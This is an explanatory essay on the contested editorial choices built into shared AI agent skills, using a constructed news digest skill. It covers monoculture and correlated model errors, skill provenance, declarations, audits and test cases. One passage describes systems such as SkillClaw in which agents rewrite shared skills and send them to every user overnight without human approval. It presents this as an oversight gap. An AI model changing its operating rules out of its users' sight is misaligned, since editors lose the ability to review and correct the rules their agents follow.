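There is also reason to expect the opposite, because people choose their skills, sometimes after comparing several, whereas they rarely choose their country's donor law. An editor who picked the digest skill because it put burst pipes ahead of council quarrels has deliberately chosen its news ranking, though not necessarily its naming rule.

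Asking people to choose might also have a larger effect on adopters than on the Google users in the search experiment, who learned little from a list of search engines they mostly knew already. An editor who saw the question "Should the digest name people charged with minor crimes?" during installation might learn for the first time that the skill already included a choice about this.

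## When many agents inherit the same choices

An adopter who keeps the digest skill's cut-off score decides what one newsletter leaves out. If every newsletter in the city uses the same skill, a story below the cut-off is missing from all of them, and readers can't find it by switching to another. Researchers call it monoculture when many decision-makers use the same decision rule. The term comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a whole region's harvest if every field grows the same crop.

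### How a better rule can leave everyone worse off

The obvious risk of monoculture is that everyone fails together when the shared rule fails. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can also do harm when nothing unusual happens. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own reviewer or a tool available to both. The tool is more accurate than either reviewer, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the reviewers make their mistakes independently. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

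Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, two firms can each do better by using a hiring tool, whatever the other firm does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to a firm. A reviewer puts the best one first 57% of the time, and the tool does so 60% of the time. (The rankings follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order.) A firm can then expect to hire someone worth:

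| | Other firm uses its reviewer | Other firm uses the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own reviewer | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the tool | 1.277 | 1.236 |

The firm gains by choosing the tool in either column. But if both firms choose it, each gets 1.236 instead of 1.241 with their own reviewers. With separate reviewers, a candidate whom one firm underrates gets an independent second look from the other. Both firms pass over the best candidate 11.6% of the time with their own reviewers and 12.7% with the tool.

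One of the two conditions makes this second look valuable. It requires that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list is worth more on average than the second. The other condition is that the firm hiring second does better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, because that rival is more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

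The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but other ranking models don't. In one of them, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's calculations, with 15 candidates, a firm did better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate independent one. A much more accurate tool also removes the problem. In the example above, both firms gain from sharing once the tool puts the best candidate first more than about 60.5% of the time.

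The loss can also be small. It is under 1% in the example above and about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that, for any number of firms and sources of advice, the firms' self-interested choices produce at least half of the best achievable total if no candidate has a negative value. This result assumes that a ranking is more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order. Without that assumption, the loss can be arbitrarily large.

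The theorem applies most directly to skills for tasks such as screening job applicants or finding exclusive stories, where only one firm can hire each person or one newsletter can run each story. It applies less directly to ordinary local news, because ten newsletters can all report the same burst pipe. Both papers also assume that a correct ranking exists, and there may not be one when editors disagree about the pipe and the council quarrel. Even so, newsletters that share a filter lose an independent second look at each story.

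### Ten newsletters and one missed story

Suppose that each of ten newsletters has a 0.3 probability of missing a given story. The chance that all ten miss it depends on how many separate filters they use:

| Filters | Calculation | Chance that all ten miss the story |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent filters | 0.3^10 | About 6 in a million |
| Six newsletters share one filter, four have their own | 0.3^5 | About 0.0024 |
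| All ten share one filter | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In every row, an average of three of the ten newsletters miss the story. Someone who tested each newsletter separately would find the same error rate each time and couldn't tell that the filters were shared.

The first two rows assume that separate filters fail independently, which is rarely true. The newsletters may get their stories from the same news agency, run on the same model or copy ideas from one another. Some stories, such as one that only a neighbourhood blog has reported, are also hard for any filter to find.

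Even a few such stories change the result a lot. Suppose one story in ten is hard, and each newsletter misses hard stories with probability 0.9 and other stories with probability 0.233. Each newsletter's overall miss rate is still 0.3. But the chance that all ten miss a given story rises from 6 in a million to about 3.5%, nearly 6,000 times as high, even though no two newsletters share a filter.

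The correlation between any two newsletters' misses is only about 0.19 in this example, but that number alone doesn't determine how often all ten miss the same story. If all ten used one common filter for 19% of stories and independent filters for the rest, the correlation would be unchanged, but all ten would miss the same 5.7% of stories.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that correlations between pairs of models can't determine how often every model in a group fails at once. In Chen's data, 67 language models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The estimate based on pairwise correlations was 2.3%. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems.

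### Different models with similar mistakes

Using different models may not protect newsletters from monoculture. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built the models.

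Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, the share would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all of the 20% were rejected in error.

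Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. They used five models with two styles of prompt each, which made ten judges. The average correlation *ρ* between the judges' errors was 0.206. For *n* judges, they calculated how many independent judges would provide as much evidence:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

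Three stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, since the average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Google models.

The overlap also depends on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, higher than the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. The correlation between Claude's and Gemini's errors was 0.74. But across the 62 tasks in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the correlation between the same two models was only 0.12.

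These studies measured errors against correct answers or human ratings. Models may be just as similar on questions with no correct answer, as suggested by the preferences for sources that many of them share.

A shared skill can make agents on different models even more alike. Wang and colleagues tested 16 open models on skills whose owners had later added a rule. The models did what the rule required in 21% to 28% of answers with the old version and in 55% to 73% with the new one. Every model moved in the same direction by a similar amount. The rules concerned commands and files, and the effect was smaller when agents carried out whole tasks, so an editorial rule might have a different effect.

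### How concentrated skill authorship is

How much monoculture skills create depends partly on how many people write the commonly used ones. Zhang and colleagues collected skills from 20,556 repositories, 47.0% of which held a single skill. The five largest repositories held 23.5% of all the skills, and the largest held 17,284, or 12.5%.

However, Gao and colleagues found that the largest repositories in their data were mostly skill libraries and marketplaces, including an archive of 8,187 skills. A library like that may contain the work of thousands of people, so counts by repository probably underestimate how many people write the rules.

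Installation counts may be a better guide to which rules reach people's agents. A few hundred skills account for most installations on Vercel's registry, but nobody appears to have published a count of the people who wrote them. *GitSkills* lists the concentration of reuse among the questions its data could help answer.

### The portability trap

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst and colleagues described the portability trap, the mistake of assuming that a rule that works in one setting will work in another when the rule depends on local facts that nobody wrote down. Software designers can fall into it because they value reusable solutions, and so tend to leave out the details of any one setting.

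A rule about names shows how this can happen with a skill. The shorter jamditis style guide has agents use only a person's surname on second reference, which is normal in American reporting. But most Icelanders don't have a family name. Their last name usually identifies a parent (Jónsdóttir means "Jón's daughter"), and they refer to one another by first name even in formal settings. An agent in Reykjavik that followed the American rule would call Anna Jónsdóttir "Jónsdóttir". Readers would find this odd, and in a story about several daughters of men called Jón, they could lose track of who did what.

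The consequences can be more serious when a skill ranks evidence. A rule that treats official documents as strong evidence is based on the assumption that officials risk punishment for falsifying records. In a country where the government controls the courts, an agent following this rule might trust a false police record over a truthful witness. The ranking could be wrong more often than right there, which would violate the assumption behind the limit that Kleinberg and colleagues proved.

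Monoculture makes mistakes harder to correct. Suppose a rule suits 95 of the 100 newsrooms that adopt it, and the other five are the only newsrooms in one country. The rule would look excellent on average, but readers in that country would have no local outlet to correct the mistake.

### What shared rules can improve

Sharing a good rule can raise standards. A volunteer who runs a newsletter alone may have no policy on corrections, and a skill written by an experienced editor could supply one. In the job market that Kim and colleagues simulated, firms hired the best people when they all used the latest models. Those models were more alike than randomly chosen ones, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

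Some applicants gained too. When every firm used the same model, successful applicants received more offers and ended up at firms they liked better. The number of applications people had time to send also mattered less. With a single shared model, someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random.

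Shared rules also make outlets easier to compare. If one newsletter counts households without water and another counts people, their reports on the same burst pipe will seem to disagree. A shared skill could instruct both to count people.

For some mistakes, independence makes things worse. Suppose each of ten newsletters has a 0.3 probability of wrongly naming a suspect. With independent rules, the chance that at least one prints the name is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. With one shared rule, it is 30%. A missed story does the most harm when every outlet misses it, but a single outlet can make a name public. Newsletters might therefore do well to choose stories independently but share a cautious rule on names.

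One correction to a shared rule can also help many people, if it reaches them. Only about one in five copied skills follows a later edit of its source. If a skill downloads its rules from the author's website, as Vercel's design skill does, the author can correct every copy at once, but can also spread a new mistake just as quickly.

Finally, agents aren't independent even before they adopt skills. Ten newsletters that use the same model may already be close to sharing one filter, with a 0.3 chance that all of them miss the story. If the newsletters were split among three skills with independent filters, the chance would fall to 0.3^3, or 0.027. This is a best case, because a skill usually adjusts a model's preferences without replacing them. Still, varied skills could make a group of similar agents more diverse.

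Adding diversity doesn't always improve decisions much, though. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority was correct only slightly more often (91.5% of the time, up from 90.0%). A panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%.

### Skills that agents write and exchange

Variety among skills also depends on who writes them. If a hundred editors each ask the same model for a news digest skill, they may get similar criteria and weights, and studies of copying would miss the similarity because no skill was copied from another. Nobody appears to have tested this, but *GitSkills* suggests that falling diversity among new skills could indicate that models are writing more of them.

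At least 14.4% of the skills that Zhang and colleagues collected have an explicit sign of AI generation, such as a note left by the software. The true share is probably higher, because many generated files have no such sign. AI agents also help maintain skills. In the sample that Wang and colleagues studied, 37.6% of skill revisions had an agent's or bot's signature, compared with 40.5% of other changes in the same repositories, so people seem to use agents on skills about as much as on the rest of their work.

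Some libraries generate skills on a much larger scale. *SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 216,938 skills. A language model pipeline produced 114,565 of them from 55,199 papers, websites and other documents, and the rest came from public sources. GPT-5.2 scored the generated skills for quality before publication. These figures describe one purpose-built library, so they don't show how common machine-written skills are elsewhere.

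Each claim in a generated skill links to an exact quotation from its source. The quotation lets a reader check where the claim came from, but it doesn't show why an agent should follow that claim. The skills also depend on the choice of sources. More than half of them come from the PLOS family of scientific journals, which Sha and colleagues chose because they are free to use, cover many fields and have a format that software can read easily. An agent with these skills may therefore pick up the habits of biology and medicine more than those of other sciences.

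Agents can also rewrite skills and pass them on to one another. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SkillClaw* with eight simulated users over six days. During the day, the users' agents worked on tasks with a shared set of skills, and the system recorded the agents' actions, any errors and the users' responses. At night, another agent compared successful and failed attempts and decided whether to revise a skill, create a new one or change nothing. The system then ran the old and new versions on tasks from that day. If the new version did better, every user's agent had it the next morning.

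Ma and colleagues report substantial improvements across the tasks. They argue that pooling many users' experience helps separate useful lessons from one person's quirks, and that the shared skills can't get worse because the system accepts only improvements. But the system judges improvement by task success and stability, so an edit that fixes an error could also add an editorial preference. One model, Qwen3-Max, did the tasks, rewrote the skills and judged the new versions, so one of its preferences could pass all three stages without a different model checking it.

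Suppose ten newsletters use such a system. Six editors tell their agents to drop stories about planning disputes because readers skip them. The system detects the pattern, adds a rule to the shared digest skill and sends the updated skill to all ten. The other four newsletters stop covering planning disputes too, and since users don't see the updates, their editors may not know why.

A model wrote this rule, and none of the six editors chose it for the other four newsletters. The engineers who built the system may never have read it, but they decided what would count as an improvement and that updates would go out without anyone's approval. The editors who installed the system also agreed, perhaps without realising it, to follow rules that didn't exist yet.

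## Ways to make inherited choices visible

The four editors whose agents stopped covering planning disputes had no chance to object, because the system updated their skill overnight without notice. It could have listed the new rule, prompted them to accept or reject it, or added a note for their readers. Skill authors can take similar steps with tools they already have. It is less certain that people would use the information, and most of the evidence comes from other fields, such as medical forms and the documentation of AI models.

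### Declaring contested choices

An author can add a short list of the skill's contested choices, giving the reason, the intended setting and at least one alternative for each. The entry for the digest's naming rule might read, "The digest names anyone charged with a crime so that readers can see whom the police charge. This rule was written for London. Some newsrooms name people only in serious cases."

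Such an entry shows adopters that editors disagree, which isn't obvious from the rule itself. The list can also include omissions, such as the lack of a rule for dropped charges.

The skill format has room for this list but no field designed for it. Under the Agent Skills specification, an author can put any pairs of names and values in the optional `metadata` field. Another optional field, `compatibility`, has space for up to 500 characters about the software a skill needs. Authors seldom fill in either, as Gao and colleagues found:

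| Optional field | Registry skills | Skills in developers' own projects |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 16.1% | 9.1% |
| Pre-approved tools | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Metadata | 13.1% | 10.4% |
| Compatibility | 4.0% | 3.2% |

By contrast, more than 99% of the skills had a description. The Agent Skills guide tells developers to have their software skip any skill without one, whereas a missing licence has no immediate effect. Authors may be filling in only what the software requires. Some fields are also rightly left blank, since most skills don't need a compatibility note.

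The body of the file is probably the best place for the list. Most agents that load skills through a special tool remove the header first, so the model never sees it. Platforms also silently ignore header fields that only another platform supports, according to *Frontmatter Compatibility*. A list in the body stays with the instructions when someone copies the file, and it takes only a few hundred tokens.

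Research on model cards gives some idea of how many skill authors would write such a list. A model card describes an AI model for the people who might use it. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) explains that the original proposal had nine sections, including one on intended use that also covers unsuitable uses. Like skills, models often reach strangers who can't easily ask the author a question.

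*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models on Hugging Face and found that about 43% had a model card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Of the cards, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations, and that share was falling. Among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, 39% had a limitations section. Card writers evidently describe what they did far more readily than what might go wrong. Hugging Face's research had found that the sections on limitations and uses were the hardest to write.

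Later studies found similar gaps. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) checked cards manually and found that 96% lacked the expected information on bias, risks and limitations, and 99% lacked any on unsuitable uses. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that many mentioned limitations but few described them in depth. Cards for popular models do better, with 12 of the 18 in *Learning From the Best* (2026) including text on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse.

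In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used software to convert the documentation of 97,940 models into standard fields. The software recorded limitations for 16.7% of the models and an intended use for none. The zero is hard to reconcile with the other studies, so the software probably missed information in the documentation. The 16.7% may be too low as well. A field can also be present without being useful. Nearly every record had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

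If skill authors behaved like model card authors, about one skill in six would have a declaration. Having a language model write the declaration would only partly help. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) found that far more sections stayed empty when the language model didn't have access to the research paper behind the AI model being described. A language model could likewise find the 0.3 weight in the digest skill, but not the author's reason for choosing it, which was a corruption scandal.

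Skill authors might write declarations if doing so brought them more users. Liang and colleagues tested this idea on models by adding detailed cards to 42 popular ones that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes to write. In one batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29%, while a comparison group showed no significant change. The other batch of 26 showed no clear effect, perhaps because the test overlapped with Thanksgiving. This is weak evidence of a benefit, but a skill's declaration would take less time to write than a model card.

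A declaration can't include choices its author doesn't recognise as choices. An editor who has named suspects for thirty years may list the weights but leave out the rule on naming suspects. A declaration can also become wrong when someone copies the skill and changes a rule without updating its entry.

### Asking adopters to decide

An author can also ask the adopter to make a choice during installation, such as whether to name people charged with minor crimes, instead of settling it in the instructions. The answer is then kept in one place, where a colleague can find and change it later.

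With active choice, the installation doesn't continue until the adopter answers. A setting with a value already filled in works differently because it is still a default.

Active choice can get people to make decisions they would otherwise put off. *Active Choice Intervention Increases Advance Directive Completion* (Josephs, Bayard and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial involving advance directives, documents in which people record what medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. The trial randomly assigned new employees to an active choice (642 people) or the usual procedure (637), and more people completed a directive when they had to make an active choice.

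But making people choose doesn't necessarily change what they choose. In the search engine experiment, Bing's market share barely rose when Google users had to pick an engine. Active choice should matter most when adopters have a preference and don't know that the skill contradicts it.

Every question also takes effort to answer. In Behavioral Science & Policy (2015), Cass Sunstein describes the decision between active choosing and default rules as "the policymaker's dilemma". If a skill asked eight questions and each took half a minute, answering them would take four minutes. Someone installing 200 such skills would face 1,600 questions and more than 13 hours of work, and would presumably click through without reading. A skill's author should therefore ask only where adopters are likely to disagree and a wrong answer could do real harm. The naming rule meets both conditions, unlike the length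 of the lead story.

Sharing the answers between skills would reduce the work. *Skilldex* (2026) describes a package manager that can install related skills as a set, with common files for conventions and templates. A newsroom could write its naming policy once in such a file for its digest, fact-checking and crisis skills to use. The package manager can also show a person the skills it proposes before the agent starts work, though the person would still have to find the contested rules in them.

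An adopter who copies the folder by hand never sees the installation questions. The agent could ask those questions before its first digest, but at night there may be nobody to answer. The skill therefore needs a fallback, which should be the easiest option to reverse. Leaving out a name is easier to reverse than publishing it, because the editor can add a missing name the next day, but readers will already have seen a published one.

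The skill's author still decides which questions to ask and which answers to offer. If the only options were "name everyone charged" and "name nobody", a German newsroom couldn't weigh each case as its press code requires. The person installing the skill may also be an engineer who has never had to make this decision.

### Keeping a record of where a copy came from

Software can link each copy of a skill to a specific version of its source and record who has written or changed it. Seddik recommends that platforms distribute these links instead of loose copies. Jia and colleagues recommend that developers who reuse other people's skills record the source repository and exact version.

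An adopter can see from these records whose rule they are using and whether the author has since changed it. The software could describe the change in plain language, for example, "The digest no longer names people charged with minor offences." It could also rerun the previous month's stories under the new rule and report that the rule would have removed two names.

This comparison needs three texts: the source when the adopter copied it, the source now, and the adopter's copy. Otherwise, the software may present the adopter's edits as changes by the author. Many copies would need this. Gao and colleagues found 689 copies that had changed both locally and at the source, and in 62.3% of cases the local version had diverged instead of including the source's change.

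The library in *Scientific Agent Skills* lists a version for every skill and an author for nearly all of them, which shows that good records are possible. But its maintainers warn that the version numbers don't measure how carefully anyone has reviewed a skill, and that even extensive revisions may not change the main number. An adopter who sees only that version 1.2 has become 1.3 can't tell whether the author fixed a typo or changed a naming rule.

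Dates matter too, because without them people could easily mistake a late copier for the source. Seddik ranked repositories by how many others seemed to have copied from them. When Seddik credited each repository only with skills it had held first, just 7 of the original top 20 stayed there.

If nobody has kept a record, an adopter could use *SkillTrace* to look for signs that one skill derives from another, though its results would be evidence of copying, not proof.

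*SkillWiki* (2026) describes a system that shows a skill's sources, earlier versions and test results as a graph people can explore. Nobody appears to have tested whether adopters read records like these. By default, agents in the system can propose, review and release changes to skills without human approval. Users can overrule a change, but only if they notice it.

A record of one skill may also miss rules that come from elsewhere. Jia and colleagues found that 8.9% of skills depend on other skills. A newsroom could, for example, keep its digest skill at a fixed version while the fact-checking skill it relies on changes. Vercel's design skill downloads its rules from a web page, so the rules could change even if the skill's version stayed the same.

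### Auditing a skill

An adopter doesn't have to rely on the author's list. A person or a model can go through the file with a codebook, a written set of questions and definitions that different readers can apply in the same way. For each instruction, the codebook could ask:

- Does it select, rank, exclude, name or rate something?
- Could an informed person defend a different rule? If so, what would that rule be?
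- Which words contain the choice?
- Does the file give a reason?

Trying to write a sensible alternative to each rule in a skill helps an auditor separate contested choices from facts. "Name anyone charged with a crime" is a contested choice because the Associated Press has a different rule, while "SKILL.md must begin with a header" has no sensible alternative. To find what the skill omits, the auditor also needs a list of questions that the instructions for any news digest should answer.

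Researchers have used models with codebooks for other purposes, with fairly good results. Seddik had two Claude models classify 150 repositories and 200 skills and quote the line that decided each answer. The two models' agreement was 0.77 for the repositories and between 0.66 and 1.00 for the questions about skills (1 is perfect). Earlier labels based only on names and descriptions agreed with one of the models at 0.41, so an auditor should read the whole folder.

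In *What Should I Do?*, Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026) had models from three companies code 726 survey responses. The models agreed with one another at 0.92, and with two of the researchers at 0.81 on a sample of 70 responses. In a study by Huang and colleagues, a model's labels for the parts of skill files matched people's labels in 88% of cases.

These codebooks mostly asked what a passage was about or what it did. Deciding whether an informed person could defend a different rule is harder, because the auditor has to know what people in the field disagree about. Even when two researchers on Gao and colleagues' study sorted skills by subject, their agreement started at 0.68 and reached 0.85 only after they discussed their differences. Nobody appears to have tested a codebook for embedded choices. Because models make similar mistakes and often miss omissions, someone who knows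 the field should check the results, ideally with someone from another country or kind of newsroom.

Next, the auditor can run an agent with the skill and compare its results with those of an agent without it. The auditor needs cases on which informed people disagree, because in ordinary cases both agents will probably make the same choice.

In Shaposhnikov and colleagues' method, the test tasks don't mention the behaviour under test, and a separate agent checks that the wording doesn't give it away. An auditor using this approach would ask for "today's city news" without mentioning suspects. The scoring would need to change, because it gives points for following the skill, while an audit should record which option the agent chose without treating either as correct. Running the skill again with only one rule reversed would help show whether that rule caused the agent's choice.

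A full audit of three choices would take 1,800 runs if each choice were tested 200 times with the skill, 200 times without it and 200 times with one rule reversed. That may be reasonable for a registry's most popular skills, but few individual adopters would do it. The results would also apply only to the models tested.

A security scan looks for signs that a skill could steal data, damage files or let an outsider control the agent. It doesn't look for inherited choices, so it would correctly raise no warning about the digest's naming rule.

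Scanners often don't register security improvements either. Huang and colleagues ran two scanners before and after 876 changes people made to improve security. With Cisco's scanner, the number of serious warnings fell after 15.2% of the changes and stayed the same after 72.3%. With Snyk's, it fell after 10.8% and stayed the same after 81.8%.

Checking a skill's format and writing is no substitute for an audit. *Skilldex* scores skills from 0 to 100 on how well they follow the format, so a skill could score 100 whatever naming rule it contains. Hong and colleagues' detector found at least one departure from recommended practice in over 99% of files, so it gives adopters little help in deciding which files to read closely.

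### Telling readers which rule applied

Readers of the digest never see the skill, but the agent can add a note: "We ranked stories by people affected (50%), conflict (30%) and prominence (20%). We left out six stories, listed below." A reader who disagrees with the ranking can then look up the six stories.

The note should come from a record of what the agent did. Models' descriptions of their own preferences often differ from their choices, so an agent could report the correct weights without having applied them. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes recording, for each run, which skills were available, which ones the agent used, and their versions. The proposal combines existing methods, and the paper doesn't present it as a finished product. If the record also included each story's ratings, ordinary software could calculate the scores and write the note.

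There seem to be no experiments on such notes in news digests. The closest research tested whether people still follow a default after learning that it is meant to influence them. In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive. Some received a form with the answers for comfort already selected, and others received one with the answers for prolonging life selected.

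According to Hagmann's slides about the study, *Warning* (2014), participants learned that the research was about defaults and that another group had the opposite answers preselected. Some learned this before they filled in the form, and the rest before they could revise it. The default still affected their decisions in both cases. The disclosure made clear that the preselected answers weren't a recommendation, so implied advice can't easily explain the result.

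Most later experiments also found that transparency does not weaken a nudge's effect. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reviews many of them, including several by Steffel and colleagues (2016), one of which tested food choices in the field. Michaelsen names a single study, by Gråd and colleagues, in which more transparency weakened the effect. The share of participants who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62% to 50%. Bruns and colleagues (2018) found that nudges can be transparent and still work, according to a summary in Coglode's *Transparency Effect*.

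Disclosing a default may make it stronger. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* combined 117 results from 23 publications and found that people followed nudges somewhat more when the researchers disclosed them. *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) found the same for online defaults when the disclosure was proactive. The review *Nudgeability* describes experiments on choosing university courses in which a default worked better when students knew that the university administration had set it. Naming an experienced editor as a skill's author might likewise make adopters less inclined to question its rules.

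These results may not apply to a working newsroom. An earlier version of the combined analysis, *'Fear of the Light'?*, notes that only two of the studies took place in the field and that most tested defaults. According to *Defaults at Work*, a field experiment on standing desks, earlier research hadn't tested disclosure in a real workplace.

Disclosure can aim to inform people or to change what they choose. The experiments suggest that it is a poor way to change choices. They don't show that it fails to inform, because someone can understand a default and still keep it. If an editor reads the naming rule, learns about the alternatives and decides to keep the rule, the disclosure has still achieved the aim of informing them.

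Researchers could test whether a declaration informs adopters by asking them what the rule is and what else the skill could have done. They could test whether it changes choices by counting how many adopters edit the rule. The two results could easily differ. If the digest's author changed the default to naming nobody, many newsrooms' digests would change without any editor learning that there was a choice.

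Readers also can't change the digest's weights, whereas the people in the experiments could change their answers. Readers can still look up a missing story, complain to the editor or read another newsletter. The research therefore applies better to a notice that adopters see during installation than to a note under the digest.

### The digest skill, rewritten

This version of the constructed skill declares its contested choices and asks the adopter to make two of them:

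```
name: city-news-digest
description: Compiles a daily digest of city news. Use when the
  user asks for local headlines or a morning briefing. Do not
  use for other questions about the city.
metadata:
  author: name of the original author
  version: "2.0"
  source: address of the original

SETTINGS
Before the first digest, ask the user about each setting marked
ASK. If nobody answers, use the fallback and mention it in the
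note.
- Weights: people affected 0.5, conflict 0.3, prominence 0.2
- Cut-off: 4
- Ties: the story that affects more people leads
- Naming people charged with a crime (ASK): everyone / serious
  cases and public officials / an editor decides each case, and
  no name appears until then / nobody. Fallback: nobody.
- Outlets (ASK): which ones to use. Fallback:
  references/outlets.md

A news skill can include a note listing its contested choices and some alternatives. For example, the skill's author could explain that the weights are meant to put practical news first in a city with one daily paper, and that stories could instead be weighted by usefulness or lasting harm. The note could also disclose that the fallback list contains the 14 outlets the author knows, and that the alternative is to consider every outlet and check each story. It could leave decisions about naming people to the newsroom,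 because laws and press codes differ, and state that the skill doesn't cover suicides or photographs of children.

STEPS
1. Collect today's stories from the chosen outlets. Then search
   for other stories and list them under "Not yet checked",
   without naming private people.
2. Rate each story from 0 to 10 for people affected, conflict
   and prominence. Save the ratings.
3. Multiply each rating by its weight and add the results.
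4. Leave out stories below the cut-off. Lead with the
   highest-scoring story. If no story reaches the cut-off, write
   no lead.
5. Apply the naming setting. If the digest has named someone and
   the charges against them fail, report that in the next digest.
6. Leave out opinion pieces.
7. Write one lead (80 words) and up to four briefs (20 words
   each).
8. End with a note listing the weights, naming setting, number of
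   outlets, headlines left out, and "city-news-digest 2.0".

Examples of leads: "Burst pipe cuts off three districts",
"Council leader resigns over contracts"
```

The new version is more than twice as long as the original but still far below the recommended 5,000-token limit. The contested choices are in SKILL.md, the main file, so they stay with the instructions even if someone copies only that file. Step 8 repeats the version number because the agent may not see the header.

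The weights remain a default because few adopters will have a firm view on whether a weight should be 0.5 or 0.47. The note lists the headlines that the agent left out, so an editor can see the effect of the weights and adjust them. The "editor decides" option makes the skill usable under the German Press Code but requires an editor to be available.

The skill still reflects its author's judgment. Someone else might object to using conflict as a criterion, or want the skill to ask about suicides instead of just stating that it doesn't cover them. An adopter can at least find these choices within a minute or two.

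### Three test cases

An adopter could use the following cases to expose three choices in the original skill. The stories are invented, so the model can't have seen them in training. The request is always "Compile today's city news digest", and the agent receives the stories below along with a few routine ones. Nobody has run these tests, so the results are predictions based on the skill's rules.

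| Choice | Main stories | Result under the original skill | Change for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The city ends a bus route that 3,000 people use, and a famous footballer argues with a nightclub owner | The footballer leads and the bus route is missing | Set the weights to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 |
| Naming | A police press release names a shop worker charged with stealing a coat | The digest names the worker | Replace the rule with "Name nobody charged with a crime" |
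| Source list | Only a neighbourhood blog that isn't on the list reports a burst pipe | The pipe is missing | Put a listed outlet's name on the same article |

In the first case, suppose the agent rates the bus story 7 for people affected, 0 for conflict and 1 for prominence, and the footballer story 1, 9 and 9. Under the original weights, the bus story scores 3.7, just below the cut-off, and the footballer story scores 5.0. Under the changed weights, the bus story leads with 5.0 and the footballer story falls below the cut-off at 3.4. The example also shows, more clearly than the formula does, that under the original weights a story with no conflict and a prominence of 1 needs at least 7.6 out of 10 for people affected to appear at all.

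The naming case can continue the next day with a short report that prosecutors have dropped the charges. The original skill has no rule for this, so the adopter would learn what their model does without one. Adding a mayor charged with bribery would show whether the agent treats a powerful official differently from a shop worker, a distinction the original rule doesn't make.

In the third case, only the outlet's name changes. If the pipe story then appears, the source list must have kept it out before. Running both versions without the skill would also show whether the model tends to avoid the blog anyway.

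Testing a rule that has a large effect doesn't take many runs. If the worker's name appears in all 20 digests with the original rule and in none of 20 with the opposite rule, the rule almost certainly made the difference. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a lead story that changes in one run out of ten, would take hundreds of runs. An editor who dislikes a result can change the matching setting in the rewritten skill and run the case again.
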